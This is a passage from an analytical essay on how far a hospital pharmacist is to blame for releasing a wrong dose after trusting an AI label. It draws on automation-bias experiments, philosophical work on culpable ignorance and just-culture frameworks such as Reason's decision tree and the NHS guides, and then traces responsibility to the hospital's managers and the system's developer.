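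Wrong advice seems to have misled people less in the modern experiment closest to the hospital case. In *Effect of Uncertainty-Aware AI Models on Pharmacists' Reaction Time and Decision-Making* (Lester, Rowell and colleagues, 2025), 30 American pharmacists compared pictures of filled medicine bottles with reference pictures, 100 times with AI advice and 100 times without. The researchers lowered the AI's accuracy from 98% to 79% so that the pharmacists would see enough errors. When the AI wrongly advised approving a misfilled bottle, pharmacists who saw only the advice still rejected the bottle 76.7% of the time, and those who also saw a chart of the AI's uncertainty rejected it 83.3% of the time. Without AI help, pharmacists rejected 81.2% of misfilled bottles, so the wrong advice seems to have done little damage. But each pharmacist saw only two such errors. With 15 pharmacists in each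 group, 76.7% and 83.3% are 23 and 25 correct decisions out of 30, and a difference of two could easily be chance.

*Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026) describes an earlier experiment in which radiologists did far worse. Dratsch and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to rate 50 mammograms with suggestions that supposedly came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to build trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. Inexperienced readers rated 79.7% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right, but only 19.8% when it was wrong.

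The difficulty of checking probably explains part of the difference. Lester's pharmacists had the reference picture on the same screen and could compare the two in seconds. A radiologist who doubts a suggestion has to interpret the whole image again, with no reference to compare it to. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a paper on medical education, cites research in which people deferred more to AI as its output became harder to verify. The pharmacist in the hospital case falls somewhere between Lester's pharmacists and the radiologist, because the kidney result would have settled the question but was three minutes away.

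Doctors who consult language models show the same weakness. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a trial in Pakistan in the summer of 2025, in which 44 physicians diagnosed six written cases with access to recommendations from ChatGPT-4o. Half of the physicians received unaltered recommendations, and the other half received recommendations with errors planted in three of the six cases. The physicians who received the planted errors scored 14 percentage points lower on diagnostic reasoning after statistical adjustment. Consulting the model was optional, and NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong* reports that about 70% did so.

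Some people are misled even when they look at evidence. *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (Chanda, Wies and colleagues, 2026) reports a study in which 46 physicians in dermatology answered questions alone and then again after seeing an AI system's answer with its cited sources. Overall accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. But in 48 decisions, the physician had started with the right answer and the AI was wrong. When physicians judged that none of the sources supported the AI's answer, they kept their own in 23 of 25 cases. When they thought at least one source did, they kept their own in only 8 of 23. The citations may not have caused the whole difference, because the researchers did not assign the sources at random and the more plausible wrong answers may also have come with more convincing sources. Still, a physician who reads a source and misjudges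 it has made some effort to check, whereas the pharmacist made none, unless the word "verified" counts as evidence.

Time pressure does not clearly make people more likely to accept an AI's wrong advice. In *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), medical experts gave up a correct judgement for the AI's wrong one in 38 of 560 AI-supported pathology judgements, or about 7%. The rate was about the same with and without time pressure, although the resulting errors seemed to be larger under pressure. The 7% understates how often experts gave way to wrong advice, because the 560 judgements include those where the AI was right. The experts also only had to make a judgement under time pressure, so the results don't show what happens when an overseer has half the time that a mandatory check requires.

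These experiments undermine the assumption that only a careless person could miss the error. They don't make a false belief reasonable merely by showing that it is common, since people often misjudge probabilities and are still wrong to do so. They also suggest that the problem isn't limited to advice from machines. Sánchez cites an experiment in which the same wrong advice harmed physicians' accuracy to a similar extent whether they thought it came from an AI system or from a human expert. If a hospital would forgive a pharmacist for trusting a senior colleague's word that the dose was fine, it needs a reason to judge a pharmacist who trusted the label more harshly.

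### Whether expertise, training and warnings help

Experience makes experts less likely to be misled by an AI system, but it doesn't fully protect them. The very experienced radiologists in Dratsch's experiment rated 82.3% of mammograms correctly in ordinary conditions but only 45.5% when the suggestion was wrong, which was still more than twice the score of inexperienced readers given wrong suggestions. *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates*, a simulation with 20 radiology residents, found a much stronger benefit from a higher level of training (odds ratio 0.09), but calls for larger studies to confirm it. By contrast, DHInsights reports an experiment in which doctors appeared no better than lay people at noticing an AI system's classification errors.

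Training is a popular remedy for automation bias, but the evidence for it is thin. People whom Skitka, Mosier and Burdick taught about the bias made fewer errors of commission but just as many errors of omission. Adding a second crew member reduced neither. The physicians in the Pakistani trial had all completed a 20-hour course on AI that covered critical evaluation of its output, but wrong advice still misled them. As Sánchez points out, the trial had no untrained group for comparison, so the course may have helped, though not enough. An overseer's general knowledge of automation bias, which Article 14 of the EU AI Act expects, is therefore a weak basis for blaming them when they show it.

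A warning about the particular case looks more promising. *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* reports a trial in which 72 AI-trained physicians could consult ChatGPT-5.1 on six cases, again with errors planted in three. Half also saw the model's accuracy on a benchmark and, for each case, an accuracy rating with a red, amber or green light, which the researchers derived from three other language models. These physicians scored 7.6 percentage points higher than the rest (confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9). Because they saw both the benchmark figure and the case ratings, the trial can't show which one helped.

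Alberdi et al. (2009) object to the word "over-reliance". They argue that it suggests a single cause, too much trust, and so leads organisations to choose training or new procedures when there are other causes. Their argument fits Skitka's students, who followed an aid that they underrated, and the pharmacist, who may have skipped the check because of the queue and would then have skipped it even with a less reliable label.

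### When ignorance excuses

Even if the pharmacist's belief was reasonable given everything they had seen, it might not excuse the release, because they had seen so little. The excuse then depends on whether the pharmacist is to blame for their ignorance. A drunk driver who fails to see a cyclist, for instance, is to blame because of the earlier decision to drink before driving. Philosophers use the term *tracing* for following responsibility for a present failure back to an earlier act that the person controlled and understood.

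Gideon Rosen's *Culpability and Ignorance* (2003) defends a strict view on which tracing may have to go a long way back. If the pharmacist sincerely thought it acceptable to skip the check, blame requires a still earlier fault, such as deciding not to read the instructions for the label. Tracing ends only at an act that the person believed at the time to be wrong, all things considered.

A pharmacist might have knowingly broken the rule, thinking it was right to do so because patients were waiting and the label was nearly always correct. By Rosen's test, even this pharmacist may be blameless, having acted on a mistaken moral judgement. Rosen accepts this consequence, and argues in a later paper that we can seldom be confident that anyone is to blame, because we can seldom tell whether people acted against their own better judgement.

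George Sher argues that people can be responsible for a wrong they didn't know they were committing. In *Who Knew?* (2009) he describes a woman who collects her children from school, becomes absorbed in sorting out a quarrel there and forgets that she has left the family dog in a hot car. She never knowingly did wrong, yet most people would hold her responsible. Sher's explanation is that she is responsible both because she had evidence of the danger and failed to meet the standard that applies to someone in her position, and because her failure came from the attitudes and traits that make her the person she is.

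Sher's account gives a divided answer about the pharmacist. Any pharmacist knows that kidney function changes and that a result goes out of date, so the evidence was available. But if seven of ten colleagues do the same thing under the same target, the omission may have more to do with the pharmacy than with this pharmacist's character. The substitution test in the just-culture literature rests on a similar idea. Critics also question whether it is fair to blame people for the effects of traits they did not choose. The legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart proposed a simpler condition that avoids this difficulty. A careless person is at fault if they had both the capacity and a fair opportunity to take the precaution. This condition suits workplaces well because an investigator can find out how long the check took and how many orders were waiting.

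Tracing responsibility back to an earlier choice is difficult when the person could hardly have foreseen the result. In *The Trouble with Tracing* (2005), Manuel Vargas imagines Jeff, who as a teenager deliberately makes himself more like the obnoxious boys he envies. Decades later, as a manager, he dismisses some employees very rudely and sees nothing wrong with it. We blame him, but as a teenager he could hardly have foreseen those dismissals. So either Jeff is not responsible, or his responsibility doesn't depend on tracing. John Martin Fischer and Neal Tognazzini reply that Jeff needed to foresee only the general kind of result, and that a boy who sets out to become a jerk can foresee that he will treat people badly.

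The pharmacist's habit raises the same question on a smaller scale. It may have begun months earlier, on a busy shift, with an order whose label was correct, when nobody could have foreseen this patient. Fischer and Tognazzini's view requires only that a pharmacist could foresee that some labels would be wrong and that a skipped check would let them through, which was the case here. But there is often no need to go back so far, because the pharmacist had a new opportunity to open the result with every order, including this one. Tracing back to the start of the habit matters mainly if skipping the check had become so automatic that the pharmacist no longer thought about it.

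### Skipping the check that would have exposed the error

A check protects patients only when something is wrong. If a reassuring label were enough to justify skipping the check, a false label would lead people to skip the step meant to catch it. An auditor makes the same mistake by leaving the ledger closed because the company's summary shows that the books balance. The summary may be excellent evidence about the books, but it doesn't justify skipping the audit.

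The fourth premise therefore needs an amendment: a person who acts on a reasonable false belief is not to blame unless they held it only because they culpably skipped a step that would have corrected it. With that change, the label's record of being right 199 times in 200 is not enough to excuse the pharmacist. The hospital presumably knew that most labels would be right and required the check to catch the ones that weren't.

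A misleading output can sometimes excuse a skipped check. The auditor's mistake is to treat a claim about the books as a substitute for the audit, but an output can also contain a false claim about the audit itself, such as that it has been done. Suppose a colleague had signed the order to confirm that she had opened the latest result and recalculated the dose. A pharmacist who relied on her signature would have thought that the check was done, not that it was pointless, and would usually have a good excuse unless the procedure required two people to do the check separately.

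A pharmacist could read "Kidney dose verified" as a prediction that the dose was right or as a report that the system had completed the required step. If the pharmacist read it as a prediction, omitting the step undermines the defence. If the pharmacist read it as a report, the defence is much stronger, although the written procedure still weakens it by assigning the step to the pharmacist. Its strength depends on what the hospital had told staff about the label, and on whether managers had seen people treat the label as a replacement for the step and said nothing.

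Lack of time is a separate excuse, because it concerns whether the overseer could have done the check, not whether they reasonably believed the output. Investigators should assess the two separately, since a pharmacist who says "there was no time" has partly admitted that the check was still needed.

### What raises or lowers the overseer's blame

| Circumstance | Usual effect on blame | In the hospital case |
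|---|---|---|
| Contradictory evidence in plain view | Raises it | Depends on whether the screen showed the date of the kidney result |
| Uncertainty stated for this particular output | Raises it if the overseer ignored it | The label gave none |
| A type of failure the overseer knew about | Raises it | The training left out old results, but pharmacists know that kidney function changes |
| Enough time for the check | Raises it; too little time lowers it | 90 seconds for a three-minute check |
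| A fluent or insistent system | Lowers it somewhat | One confident word, with no pressure from the system to accept it |
| A false report that someone or something had done the check | Lowers it substantially | The best reading of the label for the pharmacist |

Contradictory evidence counts against an overseer only if they could recognise it as contradictory. The date of a kidney result is easy to interpret once noticed, but an image that contradicts an AI system's diagnosis may look ambiguous to anyone who has just read that diagnosis. In *Keeping an Eye on AI*, Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026) write that error detection depends on whether the error is detectable, whether the overseer can identify it, and whether the available interventions work. They warn that badly designed oversight can give people responsibility for preventing harm without the power to prevent it. An overseer in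 that position has a good defence even if the evidence was on the screen.

A general disclaimer should carry little weight. Skitka's students knew that their aid could fail, and users of almost every AI system now know the same. A specific warning such as "kidney result 12 days old" helps an overseer decide which of 320 orders deserves three minutes, whereas "AI can make mistakes" does not. A pharmacist who ignored the specific warning would find it hard to argue that relying on the output was reasonable.

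How the output is presented matters because people often treat presentation as a clue to accuracy. Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues (2025) note in *Measuring and Mitigating Overreliance to Build Human-Compatible AI* that language models can present invented content in the same fluent and confident language as facts, which makes errors hard to detect. A professional should not judge a recommended dose by how well the recommendation is written. But an overseer who questions a recommendation and receives several paragraphs of plausible but false reasoning deserves credit for questioning it. Pressure from the system should also count in the overseer's favor, such as repeated prompts or a requirement to give a written reason for declining its advice.

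These circumstances interact, so an investigator can't simply count them. Ample time makes a failure to check the output harder to excuse, but only if the overseer had independent evidence to check it against. A known type of failure matters a great deal if the overseer could tell which cases it affected, and very little otherwise.

Whether the pharmacist's reliance was reasonable depends on whether the pharmacist thought the system had done the required check, which the investigator may not be able to establish. If the pharmacist did think so, the reliance was probably reasonable, given the wording of the label and the gap in the training, unless the screen plainly showed the age of the result. If the pharmacist knew that the check was still outstanding, the label's good record explains the decision to skip it but does not excuse it. The better excuse is the target, which left no time to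 check every order, but this excuse is weaker if the patient's condition gave an obvious reason to check this one.

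## Applying just-culture tests to the overseer's conduct

An employer that knows exactly what the pharmacist did must still decide whether to act against the pharmacist personally, and it could be very harsh. In the English case Alidair v Taylor (1978), Lord Denning ruled that a single failure to meet the professional standard justifies dismissal in some highly skilled jobs. Reason (1997), in *Engineering a Safety Culture*, called this a "hang them all" judgement, because everyone in such a job makes mistakes and so would eventually be dismissed. Just-culture tests are meant to identify the few people whose conduct deserves a sanction without threatening everyone else.

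### The European aviation rule

The best-known legal definition of just culture comes from aviation. *Regulation (EU) No 376/2014* (2014) defines it as a culture that does not punish front-line staff for actions, omissions or decisions "commensurate with their experience and training", but does not tolerate "gross negligence, wilful violations and destructive acts".

The legal protection comes from Article 16, *Protection of the information source*, rather than from the definition itself, and it mostly depends on somebody having reported the incident. In the version that Britain kept after leaving the EU, an employer may not penalise staff on the basis of what a reporter disclosed, and nobody may use a report against them in disciplinary proceedings. The Civil Aviation Authority, the national regulator, must not bring proceedings over an infringement it knows about only from a report, provided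 the infringement was "unpremeditated or inadvertent". A habitual short cut may not meet that condition, so a pilot who admits to one has firmer protection against the employer than against the regulator.

All these protections are lost in two situations. The first is wilful misconduct, which the regulation's definitions do not cover. The second is a "manifest, severe and serious disregard of an obvious risk" combined with a "profound failure of professional responsibility" to take the care that the circumstances evidently required, if this causes foreseeable damage or seriously compromises aviation safety. Ordinary carelessness is much less serious than this and does not remove the protections.

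The definition and the exceptions don't quite match. The definition condemns wilful violations, which, read literally, include any common short cut taken knowingly. The exceptions mention only wilful misconduct, which sounds worse. The narrower reading makes more sense, because if staff lost protection for every knowing short cut, they would stop reporting them, and the organisation wouldn't learn of practical drift until there was an accident.

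### Reason's decision tree

Airlines, railways and health services have turned the idea into charts that a manager can follow. Many descend from the one in Reason's 1997 book, which takes one unsafe act at a time through these questions:

1. Did the person intend both the act and its bad consequences? If so, this is sabotage or something like it, and probably too serious for the organisation to handle alone.
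2. Was the person affected by alcohol or an unauthorised drug? If so, a medical reason for taking it counts as mitigation.
3. Was the person knowingly breaking safe operating procedures? If so, were the procedures available, workable, intelligible and correct? Breaking good procedures is a possible reckless violation. Breaking bad ones is a *system-induced violation*, one that the organisation's own arrangements brought about.
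4. If the person was not knowingly breaking procedures, could a comparable colleague have made the same error? If not, the manager looks for a gap in training, selection or experience. An error that such a gap explains is system-induced and largely blameless. Otherwise it is possibly negligent.
5. If a colleague could have made the same error, does the person have a history of unsafe acts? The error is blameless either way, but a history suggests more training or a different job.

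The comparison with a colleague is the *substitution test*, which Reason took from Neil Johnston. A person can fail it without being to blame. Reason's example is the technician whose faulty wiring contributed to the Clapham Junction rail disaster. A well-trained technician would have done the job differently, but this one was largely self-taught and poorly supervised, so Reason blamed the system.

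Reason also made an exception for short cuts that have become largely automatic, because they don't involve a conscious decision to break a rule. A pharmacist who stopped thinking about the kidney result months ago may not be "knowingly" breaking the procedure in Reason's sense. In that case, the substitution test would come next.

A person who knowingly breaks an unworkable rule may still be partly to blame. Reason placed system-induced violations in a grey area that needs careful judgement, although he also wrote that the problem in such cases lies more with the system than with the individual. He estimated from experience, without giving data, that perhaps 90% or more of unsafe acts were blameless.

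### Marx's three kinds of behaviour

David Marx, an American engineer and lawyer who helped bring just culture into health care, uses fewer categories. In PSNet's *In Conversation with...David Marx, JD* (2007), he distinguishes human error, at-risk behaviour and reckless behaviour. *Human error* is inadvertent, like drifting over the speed limit without noticing. *At-risk behaviour* is a shortcut that increases risk, although the person has convinced themselves it is the right thing to do. *Reckless behaviour* is choosing to put others in harm's way, as a drunk driver does. Marx recommends coaching and better system design for at-risk behaviour, and punishment for recklessness.

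Marx's earlier scheme had four overlapping categories: human error, negligence, recklessness and knowing violations. Marx (2001), in *Patient Safety and the "Just Culture"*, illustrates them with a phlebotomist who is required to label blood tubes at the bedside. Her patient complains about the bright lights, so she turns them off and labels the tubes at the nurses' station. There she picks up someone else's tube by mistake and labels it too. The patient later has a bad reaction to a transfusion. Marx finds an error, negligence and a knowing violation, but no recklessness, because she saw no significant risk in moving to the nurses' station. He doesn't say whether her employer should discipline her, but he asks whether she would have told the same story if she had expected punishment, or would have claimed that she followed the procedure and had no idea what went wrong.

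Marx thinks worse of a technologist who was supposed to have a second person check a unit of blood but forged another colleague's initials instead, because she disliked the supervisor. The blood was correct and nobody was hurt. If the pharmacist ticked a box to confirm a recalculation that never happened, that would be closer to the forgery than to the phlebotomist's short cut.

Marx argues that an organisation should judge people on the quality of their choices and respond to the same recklessness in the same way whether or not it hurt anyone. By that standard, if the hospital disciplines the pharmacist for skipping the check, it should also discipline the seven in ten colleagues who do the same. If the hospital would find that absurd, it has a good reason not to single out the pharmacist whose patient was harmed.

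### The two NHS tools

England's National Health Service has published two sets of questions for managers. *A just culture guide* (2018) replaced a decision tree that an earlier NHS agency had based on Reason's work. The *Being fair tool* followed in 2025, with similar questions in a different order.

| Step | Guide of 2018 | Tool of 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Deliberate harm: did the person intend any harm? | Substitution: would comparable colleagues have acted in the same way? If not, were the person's training and supervision normal? |
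| 2 | Health: was there substance abuse or illness? | Foresight: did a protocol or accepted practice apply, and was it workable? |
| 3 | Foresight: did a protocol or accepted practice apply, was it workable and in routine use, and did the person knowingly depart from it? | Deliberate harm: is there any suggestion of recklessness, wilful neglect or intent to harm? |
| 4 | Substitution: would comparable colleagues have done the same, or did the person miss out on training or supervision? | Health: was there substance use or illness? |
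| 5 | Mitigating circumstances | Mitigating circumstances |

Under the 2018 guide, if the answer to any question in the foresight test is "no", the process ends and the manager should normally not single out the individual. The same applies if the person passes the substitution test. Managers consider individual training, supervision or disciplinary measures only if the person knowingly departed from a workable protocol that others followed and the later steps reveal no excuse.

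The guide is therefore more lenient than Reason's tree towards people who didn't know they were departing from procedure. If a pharmacist thought the system had done the required check, the guide's assessment would end at the foresight test. Under Reason's tree, the same pharmacist would still have to pass the substitution test, and the mistake might be classed as a possible negligent error.

The 2025 tool doesn't ask reviewers whether the person knowingly departed from the protocol. It also has stricter conditions of use. An investigation of the wider system must have started and led to concerns about an individual, and someone from the patient safety team must use the tool together with someone from the workforce team. If comparable colleagues would have acted the same way, the inquiry into the individual stops unless the reviewers still suspect recklessness, wilful neglect or malice.

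It is unclear whether the new tool replaces the old guide. The tool does not refer to the guide, and in June 2026 NHS England's page for the guide mentioned neither the tool nor any withdrawal of the guide. A hospital should therefore announce which one it uses before an incident, so that managers cannot choose whichever gives the answer they prefer.

### Three versions of the pharmacist's case

Small changes in the facts show how the tests differ. Version A is the case described so far. In version B, the screen also showed the old date of the kidney result, and a nurse had told the pharmacist that she doubted the dose. In version C, the system advised the pharmacist to release the order without the check because delay would endanger the patient. The aviation regulation doesn't apply to hospitals, but its exceptions are useful for comparison.

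| Test | A: as told | B: old date visible and a nurse's doubt | C: system advised skipping the check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Regulation 376/2014 | Keeps protection | May lose protection if the pharmacist noticed both warnings and dismissed them | Keeps protection unless the claim of urgency was obviously false |
| Reason's tree | Blameless error if the pharmacist thought the check was done; otherwise a system-induced violation | Possible negligent error or possible reckless violation | System-induced violation |
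| Marx's categories | Human error or at-risk behaviour | At-risk or reckless behaviour | At-risk behaviour, or the right choice if the danger was real |
| NHS guide, 2018 | Stops at the foresight test | Stops there for the skipped check, but may go further for the dismissed doubt | Stops at the foresight test |
| Being fair tool, 2025 | Stops at the substitution test | Depends on whether ignoring the nurse was reckless | Probably stops at the substitution test |

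In version A, a manager using the 2018 guide can reach an answer without finding out what the pharmacist believed. The target made the protocol unworkable for every order, and the protocol was not in routine use, since most colleagues habitually skipped the check.

The answer for the skipped check is the same in version B, because the nurse's doubt doesn't make the protocol any more workable across a shift or any more widely used. But the guide is applied to one action at a time, and dismissing the nurse's doubt was a separate action. Following up a colleague's specific concern is surely accepted practice, and the pharmacist could have spent three minutes on this one order.

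NHS England's *Scenarios to support training in using a just culture guide* (2018) includes a very similar case. A pharmacist called Grant picks up the wrong epilepsy drug. The patient's mother notices that the medicine looks different, and Grant's delivery driver rings to ask whether the packaging has changed. "Yes, probably," Grant replies, without checking. The trainers' notes list the dispensing error and the dismissed question as separate actions. They also suggest discussing Grant's state of mind as a mitigating circumstance, because he had just learned that his wife would probably get bad news from the hospital. The pharmacist in version B has only a long queue as mitigation. That would probably justify coaching rather than discipline, unless the pharmacist had understood the nurse's point and ignored it.

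The judgment in Version C depends on how urgent the order was. Reason follows the legal rule that taking a foreseeable risk is reckless only if the risk is unjustifiable, which depends on its probability and the value of the activity. Surgeons know that their patients may die, but that does not make operating reckless. By that rule, a pharmacist who knew that the patient might die within minutes could reasonably accept a 1 in 200 chance that the label was false. If the order was for a routine tablet due the next morning, a three-minute delay could not have mattered, and any pharmacist should have noticed that the advice made no sense. The investigator should therefore find out what the pharmacist knew about the patient before giving much weight to the system's advice.

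### Where a misleading AI system strains the tests

All the tests either predate the kind of system in the hospital case or do not cover it. The first difficulty concerns the words "experience and training" in the European definition. Baumgartner and Malakis, writing in HindSight, EUROCONTROL's safety magazine, list technical subjects that controllers might need to learn before working with AI assistants, such as overfitting and data validation. They conclude that the burden moves to the organisation, which must provide the training. They also treat the opacity of these systems as the organisation's responsibility.

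This gives the pharmacist a good argument, but the required training could be very short. One sentence would have been enough, with no explanation of overfitting: "The label may rest on an old kidney result." An employer could also misuse the training clause by giving everyone a general AI course and then blaming them for each error. The experiments on automation bias suggest that such courses don't reliably prevent it, so the manager should ask whether the training covered this type of failure.

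Experience can count against the pharmacist, since every pharmacist learns that kidney function changes. But experience with an AI system may go out of date. Baumgartner and Malakis point out that these systems can change as they learn from new data. Many stay fixed between updates, but each update can also change how they behave. If the developer changed how the system selects kidney results last month, its record of 199 correct labels in 200 may not apply to the current version.

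The substitution test has a different weakness. It excuses any bias most colleagues share. In the flight experiment Skitka describes, only one student followed none of the aid's wrong instructions, so almost anyone who followed one could claim that a substitute would have done the same. As people rely more on a system that is usually right, more of them will skip checking it, and each of them will pass the substitution test more easily.

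How easy it is to pass the substitution test also depends on its wording. Johnston asks whether a substitute would be likely to behave differently. With seven in ten colleagues skipping the check, the answer is "probably not". Reason also suggests asking colleagues whether they could be sure they wouldn't have done the same, and very few honest people could be. Elsewhere he asks only whether a competent colleague *could* make the same error. By that standard, a mistake that only one pharmacist in a hundred would make might count as blameless.

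This is less of a problem if managers remember that passing the test is good evidence that punishing one person would be unfair and would not fix much, but not evidence that the practice was safe. Marx's example is doctors who fail to clean their hands between patients. He estimates that about half comply with the official standard on their rounds, and nobody coaches them about it, so behaviour that looks reckless to an outsider has become normal.

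AI systems could also make the test more rigorous. A hospital that saved the original screen could show it to pharmacists from elsewhere and see how many open the kidney result, instead of asking them to imagine what they would do. They should work under the same time limit, and the order should be one of many they review. Even then, people who know someone is watching may be more careful, so the experiment would probably underestimate how many would skip the check on an ordinary day.

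The word "knowingly" causes the most trouble in version A, because a yes-or-no answer doesn't fit a pharmacist who knew the protocol but thought the system had already carried it out. The *Decision making chart* from Traficom, the Finnish transport authority, is better here because it has separate questions for whether people followed the procedures and whether they thought they were following them. Its possible explanations include that people did not realise their actions were abnormal, or that they thought the procedure would not get the job done.

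Another NHS training case has the same difficulty without any AI. Only doctors who have passed a hospital's own assessment may confirm from an X-ray that a feeding tube is in the right place. A nurse, Black, usually checks the list of approved doctors, but both computers are busy, so she asks the doctor whether he has had the training. He says he has, meaning that a colleague at another hospital once showed him what to look for. He misreads the X-ray, and liquid feed enters the patient's lung. Black knew she had not checked the list, but she had asked a relevant question and received a misleading answer. If she deserves leniency, so does a pharmacist who took "verified" to mean that the check was complete. Black's case for leniency is somewhat stronger because she sought the assurance herself, whereas the pharmacist accepted one that appeared automatically on the screen.

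The foresight test also has two meanings, and in version B they give different answers. The NHS's version concerns protocols. Vietnam Airlines presents an older version, from Reason, which concerns whether the person knowingly did something that an average operator would recognise as likely to increase the chance of an error. The NHS's version immediately clears the pharmacist who skipped the check, because the protocol was unworkable. Under Reason's version, the visible date and the nurse's doubt count heavily against the pharmacist, because an average pharmacist would have seen that releasing this order was riskier than releasing most. Reason's version suits AI oversight better, because an overseer who cannot check everything should at least react to signs that a particular output is wrong.

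### Who draws the line

Sidney Dekker's best-known objection to just culture is that its supporters worry about where to draw the line between acceptable and unacceptable behaviour, when it matters more who draws it. In his view, people with authority attach blame to an act rather than discover it there. An article in HindSight (2023) states the assumption he attacks, that a just culture depends on the organisation's ability to draw a clear line.

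The objection is a serious one in the hospital case. The managers who judge whether the check was workable also set the target of 40 orders an hour, so they have an interest in finding that it was. Marx provides some evidence that judgements depend on more than conduct. When his firm asks hospital staff about a nurse and a doctor who both fail to clean their hands, it finds "radically different views" of how to hold each accountable. He also accepts that local culture determines what counts as reckless.

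Giving the decision to people who do the work helps, but only partly. Aerospace Corporation's *Just Culture and the Psychology of Failure* (2026) argues that only someone with first-hand knowledge of a messy system can judge what went wrong, and that checklist-style fixes ignore the context. Reason likewise wanted a "jury" of peers to decide whether a procedure was appropriate and whether others might have made the same error. But colleagues who skip the same check have an interest in excusing it. Pharmacists from another hospital would know the work without the same stake in the result.

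Dekker's objection also doesn't show that an organisation would be fairer without written tests. Somebody would still decide whether the pharmacist kept the job, but would have less need to explain the decision. The better remedy is to limit the discretion of whoever decides which conduct is acceptable. The European regulation requires organisations to consult staff representatives before they adopt internal just-culture rules, and lets employees report breaches of its protections to the regulator. Some questions also leave little room for interpretation. For example, a person needs no authority or special insight to tell whether a three-minute check fits into 90 seconds.

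### Whether assessors agree

A clear line would be of little use if people put the same act on different sides of it. The most direct evidence comes from Lorenzo, Gil-Hernández and colleagues (2026), in *Classifying Unsafe Health and Care Behaviors in the Context of Just Culture*. They showed short cartoon videos of incidents in clinics, hospitals and nursing homes to 449 people in Spain, including health professionals, managers, journalists and patients' representatives. The participants classified each unsafe act as honest error, at-risk behaviour or reckless behaviour, and the researchers compared the answers with a classification they had settled on beforehand.

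Only 48.4% of the 2,610 usable answers matched the researchers' labels, though this was better than the roughly one third expected from choosing among the three labels at random. Participants did best on reckless acts, where 67.4% of answers matched. Of the acts that the researchers considered at-risk, participants called 46.0% at-risk, 29.8% reckless and 24.2% honest error. A knowingly skipped check like the pharmacist's normally belongs in the at-risk category, so one panel might offer coaching and another might start disciplinary proceedings.

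Disagreement in ordinary cases is probably lower than in the study, because the researchers chose acts near the boundaries. The reference classification was their own consensus, so a mismatch doesn't prove that the participant was wrong. Each participant answered alone, with definitions but without a sequence of questions like the NHS guide's, so the results don't show how consistently trained reviewers would apply such a guide. However, none of the videos showed a death, and outcome bias could make real panels less reliable after a serious injury.

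More precise instructions may slightly improve agreement between reviewers. In *Development and validation of a novel tool for identification and categorization*, reviewers classified non-technical errors associated with deaths after surgery, such as poor communication or leadership. After the researchers refined the tool, overall agreement rose from 0.64 to 0.69, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the level expected by chance. But agreement about situational awareness, which is especially relevant to overseeing an AI system, fell from 0.89 to 0.79. The reviewers also classified only the type of error and did not judge whether anyone deserved blame.

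ECRI's *The differences between human error, at-risk behavior, and reckless behavior* reports that leaders often define the three behaviours correctly, but their human resources policies keep an unjust disciplinary process in place. A hospital could make discipline fairer by having two reviewers classify the act separately, without knowing what happened to the patient, and choosing the milder response if they disagree. If trained reviewers can't agree that an act was reckless, its wrongness was probably not obvious to the person who did it.

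### Starting with the individual

The other main criticism is that the charts begin with one person's conduct even though most of the causes lie in the system. Reason's tree starts with the individual's intentions and reaches training only after the person has failed the substitution test. A manager who uses it after the accident will spend most of the time on the pharmacist and may never ask who set the target.

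The NHS tools partly address this. The 2018 guide comes with a warning that it can't replace a full investigation, and the 2025 tool can't be used until an investigation of the wider system has begun. In version A, the pharmacist's managers probably shouldn't use the 2025 tool, because the pharmacist's conduct doesn't stand out from that of colleagues.

But these safeguards mainly help managers decide when to stop looking at the individual. They don't establish who should answer for an unworkable protocol. One of the NHS training cases offers a hint. A doctor and a nurse can't get an oxygen cylinder to work while moving a very ill patient, because nobody has taught them how to turn on the new design. Only 22% of the hospital's nurses had attended the training. The trainers' notes suggest applying the guide to the doctor, the nurse and also the committee chairman, who approved a badly written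 email about the change and had no plan to monitor who received training.

The hospital can apply the same tests to the manager who set the target of 40 orders an hour and to whoever left old results out of the training. It can ask whether they knew how long the check took and whether another manager would have set the same target. But the label came from an outside company, and the hospital has no authority to apply the guide to that company's designers.

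## Tracing responsibility to the deployer and the developer

The hospital can't discipline the company's designers, but an investigator can still ask what they decided and what they knew. The investigator works backwards from the pharmacist's act, asking which earlier decision made the pharmacist more likely to skip the check, who made that decision, what they knew at the time, and what else they could have done. The investigator then asks the same about whatever led to that decision. For example, a manager set the target of 40 orders an hour, but may have done so because a director refused to pay for more staff.

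Every decision has earlier causes, so the investigator can use the control and knowledge conditions to decide where to stop tracing them. An earlier decision matters to blame if the person who made it could have decided otherwise and knew, or should have known, that it made this kind of harm more likely. That excludes the technician who filed the old kidney result, but probably not the manager who set the target. Managers and designers deserve the same protection from hindsight as the pharmacist, so the investigator should judge the target by what the manager knew when setting it.

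### The hospital's decisions

| Decision | Test question | Answer in the hospital case |
|---|---|---|
| Workload | Could a competent person complete every required step at the required pace? | No. The check takes three minutes and the target allows 90 seconds |
| Staffing | Were there enough people to follow the procedure? | No. Checking 40 orders takes two hours, so the hospital needs at least two pharmacists for the orders it gives to one |
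| Training | Did staff learn how this particular system goes wrong? | No. The training never mentioned old results |
| Tolerance of routine departures | Did managers know that staff skipped the step, or could they easily have found out? | They could have found out from their own figures |
| Counting the check as a safeguard | Did anyone measure how many errors the check catches in practice? | Nothing suggests it |

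The manager might reply that pharmacists were free to miss the target. The strength of this defence depends on what happened to those who missed it. If the three colleagues in ten who still do the check have received warnings about slow work, the hospital was in effect ordering people to skip the check. If managers had told staff to put the check first and accepted 20 orders an hour without complaint, the pharmacist would have much less of an excuse.

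Managers would also find it hard to claim that they didn't know about the short cut. Anyone who releases 40 orders an hour cannot be spending three minutes checking each one, so managers who saw that staff were meeting the target could have worked out by simple arithmetic that staff were skipping the check. A manager who never made the connection may have been careless rather than dishonest.

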